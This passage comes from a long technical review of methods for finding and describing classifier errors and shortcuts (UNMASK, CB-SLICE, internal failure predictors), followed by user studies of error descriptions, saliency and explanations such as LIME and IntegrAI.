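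So far, the method has used the labels but not the classifier's answers. The next step examines pairs in which the feature points to the wrong label. For example, "The shop stayed closed" entails "The shop did not open", although the second sentence contains "not". If BERT calls such pairs contradictions more often than pairs without a negation, it may be relying on the negation. This is the closest UNMASK comes to a search for errors, since "contradiction" is always the wrong answer for these pairs. All ten features passed this test for both models.

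Passing does not prove reliance, because pairs with a negation might be difficult for some other reason. In the last step of the test, GPT-4o therefore edits each text to remove the feature while keeping the relationship between the sentences. Take the contradictory pair "The shop opened at nine" and "The shop did not open". An edit could change the second sentence to "The shop stayed closed", which removes "not" and keeps the contradiction. The line of code confirms that the feature has gone, and a different language model, Qwen, checks that the correct label is still the same. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The program then computes

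shift = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where p is the classifier's probability for the label that goes with the feature. If BERT's probability of a contradiction falls from 95% to 85%, the shift is −10 points. Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as one the model relies on if the average drop exceeds a set minimum, 3 points in these tests, and is statistically significant.

### What the edits showed

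Nine of the ten features passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in three training runs of each model. These are five of them:

| Feature | Label it goes with | Odds ratio | Average shift in points | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share over half their words | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence has a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
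| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Each sentence has a word like "all" or "never", and only one has a negative word | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The shifts are evidently BERT's, because RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the three features that only BERT relied on. Those features had passed the earlier screening for RoBERTa, which means it made a particular mistake more often when they were present. Yet removing them hardly changed its answers. This is the clearest evidence here that a condition can accompany errors without the model relying on it.

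The combination in the last row probably failed because there were too few examples for a significant result. It occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, or some 17 pairs in a sample of 5,000, and its average shift of 7.4 points is almost as large as the one for negation, which passed. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as a sign that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it, but the result doesn't show that BERT ignores the combination.

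The edits are also imperfect. In a check of 100 accepted edits, six changed the correct label. In the worst case, the classifier could have been right to shift its probability by 100 points on each of those six, which would produce an average shift of 6 points without any shortcut. That is too small to explain the effect of shared words, but it is close to the smallest shifts that passed, which were just under 7 points. An edit also changes other things. For example, "The shop stayed closed" has lost the word "open" as well as "not", and it is shorter.

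For sentiment, UNMASK tested 13 features, such as the presence of "superb" or "excellent", on two collections of reviews, and BERT relied on none of them. The average shifts were 0.3 and 0.7 points. This doesn't mean that BERT ignores sentiment words, which a sentiment classifier must use to get its answers. The edits have to keep the review's sentiment, so an editor who removes "superb" has to leave the review just as positive in some other way, and the classifier's output evidently changes little. If someone deleted the word, as LIME does, the probability might well fall. UNMASK therefore measures whether a model depends on particular wording when the meaning stays the same, which is the right thing to measure for shortcuts.

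In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten features passed for both models. Six of them included words for race, religion or sexual orientation. Edits that removed these words lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 43 to 52 percentage points. These figures are probably too high for any single feature, because GPT-4o removed all the features present in a comment at once. When it removed them one at a time, one feature, interjections, no longer passed for BERT.

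Ravuru and Srivastava also used the features to retrain the models. Their best method for sentence pairs trains a small model on only the shortcut features, and gives less weight to examples that the small model confidently gets right. They tested the retrained models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words, as in "The dog chased the man" and "The man chased the dog". BERT's accuracy rose by 12.58 points, from 52.4% to 65.0%, and fell by at most 1.2 points on ordinary pairs. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. The improvement on HANS is independent evidence that BERT had relied on shared words, but weaker evidence that the editing step is useful. On the toxicity data, retraining BERT with only the nine features that passed the stricter test was 1.2 points better than using all ten, which is less than the variation between runs.

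UNMASK would miss many of the weaknesses that PREMISE finds because it starts from associations between features and labels rather than from errors. For example, a model may be unable to count even if "how many" isn't associated with a particular answer. UNMASK is also limited to features that a line of code can test, which excludes topics and styles. Although its edits don't depend on errors, it would also miss a shortcut in a model that makes no mistakes on the available data, because every feature would fail the screening. The two approaches could be combined by taking an error condition from PREMISE, editing it out of each question, and checking whether the model's answers improve.

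### Finding the concepts behind an error

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that methods such as Domino get their descriptions from a separate language model, so a description may fit the misclassified images well and still have nothing to do with how the classifier went wrong. They avoid this by studying concept bottleneck models, which estimate whether each of a list of named concepts is present in an image and then predict the class from those estimates alone. For example, a bird classifier might estimate whether "medium size" and "lake in the background" are present before predicting "waterbird".

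Because the class depends only on the concepts, researchers can switch a concept on or off and observe what happens to the answer. CB-SLICE does this for every misclassified image in a held-out set. The score of a concept is

score = (1 − c) × D(off) + c × D(on)

where c is the model's estimated probability that the concept is present, and D(off) and D(on) measure how far the predicted class probabilities move when the concept is switched off or on. The method keeps the concepts with the highest average scores for each class, groups the misclassified images by their estimates for those concepts, and then repeats the switching to find out which concepts determine membership of each group. Those become the group's description.

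The score doesn't use the concept's true value, so a concept that the model predicts wrongly with high confidence can score lower than one it predicts with low confidence. For example, if the model gives a 99% probability that a bird is of medium size, switching the concept on changes almost nothing, and the effect of switching it off counts for only 1% of the score. Setting each concept to its true value and counting how many errors disappear would be more direct, and the method already needs the labels for this.

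Even so, the descriptions can be informative. In a collection of images where most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, CB-SLICE found a group of landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds because it wrongly estimated their size as medium. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The model classified around 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its mistakes.

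In another test, the model had to add pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 3. One group of errors arose because the model read a 3 on the right as a 2. In a second group, it recognised both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. The researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red, and this group contained the pairs that weren't red. This second group is a counterexample to Konforti and colleagues' argument that systematic errors in these models must originate in the concept estimates, because the model had the concepts right and drew the wrong conclusion from them. A developer who knows the difference can add more varied handwriting to the training data to address the misread 3s, and more pairs of 1s that aren't red to address the wrong sums.

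The researchers also measured how well the method recovered groups of errors they already knew about. On average, between 78% and 100% of the ten images most typical of each matching group belonged to the known group, depending on the dataset and how they trained the model. For Domino, the range was 41% to 86%.

But CB-SLICE can't be used on a black box. It needs a model built on named concepts, and someone has to supply those concepts and their labels. The bird data had 112 concepts for the birds alone. A company that trained such a model to investigate its existing classifier would learn about the new model's errors, which may differ from those of the existing one. If the real cause of an error is missing from the list of concepts, the method will describe the error using concepts that are on the list.

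### Predicting failure from inside the model

Lee and colleagues make the general case for looking inside a model. They argue that interpretation can help people fix known failures, detect faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and anticipate failures, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns lowest, as meeting none of them.

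Li and colleagues nevertheless had some success with attention. An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines how much to draw on each earlier symbol. They looked for heads that, at the end of a string, gave clearly different weights to the places where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. A model that follows the nesting rule has to keep track of these places. The researchers looked only at familiar strings, on which all the models gave nearly the same answers.

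Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head later rejected most of the invalid new strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head. This answers the first thought experiment, at least for small models, because attention patterns could often distinguish models that errors on familiar strings could not.

Two further results make this less impressive. On models held back from the analysis, predictions based only on training settings, such as the number of layers, scored 0.95, while predictions based on the attention heads scored 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. The attention heads gave better predictions only for settings that were new to the predictor, scoring 0.73 against 0.54.

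The researchers also tested causes by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with one common type of these heads then followed the nesting rule more closely, so the heads were a sign of the rule even though they interfered with it. Li and colleagues accept this and defend prediction as a goal in its own right. By that standard, their attention heads are much like an error condition, because both help predict what a model will do even if neither is the cause.

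Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, tried to predict failures in a model that outlines tumours on medical scans. They used sparse autoencoders, the type of network that BehaviorBox uses to find groups of words, to break the model's internal activity into features. When the outline was poor, fewer features were active, and more weakly. The title's phrase is a psychological term for the unease people feel when they may have made a mistake, used here for this measurable pattern.

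A classifier learned to recognise poor outlines from these features on one collection of prostate scans and was then tested on another. Given one poor and one good outline, it ranked them correctly 73.6% of the time. Methods based on the model's confidence in its output scored between 48% and 53%, which is no better than guessing.

The comparison gives the internal features an advantage, because Ma and colleagues trained their classifier on examples of failures and the confidence methods had no such training. A classifier trained on the outlines themselves, or on simple properties of the scans, would have been a fairer comparison. The explanations are also limited, because some of the features that best predicted failure had no meaning that people could interpret, although two radiologists agreed with the anatomical labels of a selection of features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their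 method shows which features occur with failures, but not how they cause them.

Other studies have found similar signals. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) examines models that control robots. Of the 30 attempts in which one internal feature was most active, 29 failed, across four tasks. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) predicts when GPT-2 small, an early language model, will fail to complete a sentence with the right name. All 24,576 features together scored 0.93 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing, and a single feature scored 0.84. The paper calls the signal lexical, meaning it is tied to particular words, so an error condition might have captured much of it from the sentences alone.

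### The reply from those who study only outputs

If an internal difference matters to users, it must change the output for some input, so a person can look for that input instead of examining the model's internals. This is much easier in the parentheses case. Li and colleagues had to know about the nesting rule before they could look for heads that track it, and anyone who knows the rule can type `))((` and read the answer. Examining the internals has an advantage when nobody has thought of the right test, but then it is also harder to know what to look for.

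Queries can reveal a great deal about a model that takes few inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model investigated programs that predict patients' outcomes, including some programs with planted flaws. It could only submit made-up patients and read the predictions. It took a median of 16 minutes to produce an imitation of each program, and the imitations differed from the originals by an average of 0.126 on the log-odds scale, or about 3 percentage points for a patient with a 50% risk. This approach is much harder to use with text, because no one can test a useful share of all possible sentences.

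*Tri-Info* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much access to a model's internals helps. It predicts failures in robot models, and the researchers tested it both on a model's internal activity and on the robot's actions and joint positions, which an outside observer could record. Under familiar conditions, all versions performed about the same, scoring between 0.876 and 0.897. Under unfamiliar conditions, the internal version scored 0.865 and the external one 0.794. Error descriptions are also least reliable under unfamiliar conditions, because they are based on errors on older data and the labels needed to update them usually arrive late.

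## What people learn from error descriptions and from explanations

A description of a model's errors or an explanation of a single prediction is useful if it helps people predict where the model will fail on new inputs or decide when to rely on its answers. Researchers can test whether it does either.

People can easily understand and apply a false description, so neither test measures whether the account seems clear. The user studies of DISCERN and Spotlight included neither test.

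### Guessing a weakness from a group of errors

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people can work out where a model fails by looking at a slice. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and chose five kinds: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They counted a photograph as an error if the model missed the object in it.

Domino and PlaneSpot each selected 20 slices. For comparison, the researchers made 20 groups of randomly chosen errors, to imitate a developer looking through a model's mistakes. Fifteen computer science students each examined 12 groups of 20 images, with the model's errors outlined in red. For each group, they described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, marked the images that fitted their description, and rated how hard it was to write. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

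The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description and found at least 15 for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 points lower than on typical photographs of the same object. Of the 136 descriptions, 51% were correct.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
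|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The standard errors, about 7 to 8 points, appear to be calculated as if the descriptions were independent, although each student wrote 12 of them. So the real uncertainty is probably larger, but a difference of 38 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

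The students found slices from both tools easier to describe than random errors, but descriptions that fitted most of the images were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two tools.

The students also often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the tools' 40 slices, including one of broccoli on pizza. For 30%, each student gave a different description. Different descriptions of a slice can all be true, but a developer who asks only one person may miss some of them.

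### Why a convincing slice can mislead

Johnson and colleagues expected that fit would not predict correctness, because the tools are designed to return groups with many errors. The model in their study detected 83% of the giraffes. Suppose that 200 photographs show a giraffe beside a tree and the model misses the giraffe in 34 of them, its usual 17%. A tool that looks for similar images with many errors might return 20 of these photographs, including 16 in which the model missed the giraffe.

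The true performance gap for giraffes beside trees is zero, but this slice makes "the model misses giraffes beside trees" seem well supported. Every image in it shows a giraffe beside a tree, and the model fails on 80% of them. The slice contains 16 of the 34 misses but only 4 of the 166 successes. Studying it more closely would not help, because the other 162 successes are not in it. Several students asked to see more images, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for examples that contradict a person's description.

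PREMISE avoids this problem because it counts every question that contains a pattern, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

Checking the descriptions was also difficult. The researchers found matching photographs with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, and then inspected the results by hand. CLIP tends to select clear, typical pictures. The object detector found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP rated most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The researchers therefore compared each description's photographs with others that CLIP had selected. When they used all photographs of the object instead, fewer descriptions counted as correct, but the main findings held, so the 51% figure is less reliable than the ranking of the tools.

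The study was small and used photographs, so its percentages may not apply to text. But a tool that selects texts because the model got them wrong can mislead people in the same way.

### How people read highlighted words

Software often shows a feature attribution for text by shading the words, with stronger colours for more important ones. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, studied whether people read these colours as intended. They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words in random shades of red. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shade was the only information about importance, so nothing else should have affected the ratings.

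The shade had by far the largest effect, but other properties mattered as well. The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 English speakers and real attributions from Integrated Gradients. These properties had a statistically significant effect on the ratings:

| Property | English, random shades | German, random shades | English, real attributions |
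|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's shade within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| How positive or negative the word is | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
| Position, capital letters and grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

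In the first study, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise was perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed what the colours showed with their own view of what should matter. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would be important.

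This habit makes shortcuts harder to find, because they are often words that seem irrelevant. If LIME highlights "Posting" and a reader assumes the word can't matter, the reader will miss the most useful part of the explanation.

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections. Showing importance as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to offset the expected misreadings stopped ratings from gradually changing over the series of sentences, but introduced a new distortion related to word length. Most of the other effects remained. The study measured how people perceived importance, so it doesn't show whether these misreadings lead to worse predictions about the model.

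### Predicting a model's answers from explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested such predictions directly. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and used two models, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted income from census records.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's answers to altered inputs, first without explanations and then with them. The model got half of the inputs wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by working out the correct answer and assuming the model would give it.

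Without explanations, participants predicted 62.7% of the answers correctly for reviews and 70.7% for census records. The table shows how explanations changed this, in percentage points with 95% margins of error and both tests combined:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| LIME, Anchors and two other methods together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

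The margins for film reviews are so wide that LIME could have improved predictions by ten points or made them eight points worse. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that explanations of text help, but doesn't show that they are useless. LIME's improvement on census records was statistically significant (p = 1.4%). But the researchers tested five kinds of explanation on two datasets, and a Bonferroni correction for these ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.5%.

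One film review shows why local explanations can be hard to apply to other texts. The model classified it as positive, and the anchor for that prediction was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and did not help participants predict the new answer. LIME gave small weights to the changed words, although changing them together made the model's answer negative.

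Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings made better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. As in the study of slices, people's impressions did not reliably indicate whether a description or explanation had helped them.

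Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers use a model in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes training one model to predict another's answers from the text and an explanation. According to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models used this way "can bypass explanations". If the predicting model can work out the answer from the text alone, its success doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

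### Learning from experience where a system fails

People can also learn where a system fails by using it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and a program called Marvin recommends whether to label each one defective. Players who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button to see the correct answer, but then they earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only when Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

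The rule for defects was random, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin made mistakes. In one game, Marvin was wrong about small circles. One player first learned to avoid small red circles, later noticed that small blue ones were a problem too, and needed about half the game to work out that colour didn't matter.

The researchers recruited 25 online workers for each version of the game. Players earned more when one combination of features, such as "red and square", described Marvin's errors than when two did. They generally earned less when the objects had more features.

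Players also learned more when Marvin's errors were consistent. In three versions of the game, Marvin was wrong about 70%, 85% or 100% of the objects in a group and always right about the rest. More players made the best choice as these games went on. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects in the group and 15% of the others, and the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to half.

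That last version is the most like a real classifier. In the earlier worked example, the model was wrong on 80% of the questions with a certain word and about 17% of the rest. But the payments also made this version less rewarding. With an error rate of 15%, accepting earns an average of

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

instead of 4 cents, so players lost little by being cautious. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to exclude people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried but failed to learn, so the results may be too optimistic about how well people learn from experience.

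No one in this study saw a description of Marvin's errors, so the study shows which kinds of error are easy to discover but not how much a description would help. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) noted that little research had compared how people respond to different patterns of error.

### Warning people while they work

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings about where an AI fails. They recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and the warnings.

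The researchers wrote the AI's answers so they could control its errors. The AI got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. For the hotel reviews, the weak groups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A computer can easily check both conditions. When an item belonged to a weak group, the warning described how often the AI was right about such items or how often it confused two classes.

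People who saw the AI's answers with warnings were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw the answers without warnings. They did significantly better than people without an AI on the hotel reviews and the birds, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the AI's answers.

Warnings clearly helped with only one of the six weak groups, which contained two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell the species apart when working alone, but many accepted the AI's wrong answers if they had no warning. On the satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time, so they needed little help from the AI or the warnings. A warning seems to help most when people would otherwise miss the AI's error but can find the right answer themselves.

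The hotel review results show that people may not know how to use a correct warning. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, reversing its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answers in both weak groups and accepted the others would get 26 of 30 right, or 87%. The AI alone got 73% right, and the average participant did worse than the AI in every condition. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that these warnings did not make it clear enough what to do.

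They also found that people with warnings tended to rely more on the AI when no warning appeared, although the published tests do not show a significant difference from people who saw the AI without warnings. Relying more on the AI helps if the warnings cover most of its errors, but it is risky if the warnings miss most of them, as the word in the worked example does.

### Teaching people when to rely on a model

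Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people rules before they started work. Whether someone should use a model's answer depends on their own ability as well as the model's. If a model correctly classifies 60% of photographs taken in fog, compared with 80% overall, fog is a weakness, but a person who correctly classifies only 50% of the fog photographs should still use the model's answer.

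The IntegrAI method starts with records of people's own answers and of how often they relied on the AI. It looks for groups of similar inputs on which people would do better by relying either more or less on the AI. A language model describes each group and refines the description using counterexamples, much as in DISCERN.

One task was to detect traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In each lesson, participants answered an example and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw a description of the group the example came from, the accuracy of people and of the AI on that group, and a recommendation. The other task was to answer multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5. About 50 people took part in each condition. These are their accuracies:

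| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons beforehand | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With practice and feedback, but no descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |
| With recommendations during the task | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, which was significant after correction for multiple tests. Practice and feedback on groups chosen by Domino, without descriptions, produced a smaller improvement that was not significant. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the two kinds of training differed by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so the study does not show that the descriptions were the reason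 the lessons helped.

All participants who used the AI, including those without lessons, received a card showing its accuracy on certain groups of photographs. For example, it was right on 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% of those with none. These two figures can't serve as warnings, because people would need to know the true answer to tell which group a photograph belongs to. The card also listed groups that people could recognise, such as photographs without cars, so comparing participants with and without lessons measures what the lessons add to a simple error description.

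In an earlier study with a simulated AI, Mozannar and two colleagues asked participants to write their own descriptions of the groups after seeing examples. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest. This led the researchers to generate the descriptions automatically.

Lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Recommendations alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points, but the drop was not significant after correction. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons did not help because GPT-3.5 was so much better than people at the task, and because everyone saw GPT-3.5's one-sentence explanation of each answer. Some of these explanations stated that the question could not be answered from the information given, so people had a warning even without the lessons.

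None of these studies directly compares error descriptions with input-level explanations. The multiple-choice task comes closest, but it tested whether rules help people who already have explanations. Those explanations were also sentences written by the model rather than attributions to words. A direct comparison could give error conditions to one group and LIME's explanations to another, then ask both to identify a text classifier's errors on new inputs. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because someone who never expects an error can still score well. Researchers would need to count the errors each group finds and the correct answers it wrongly rejects.
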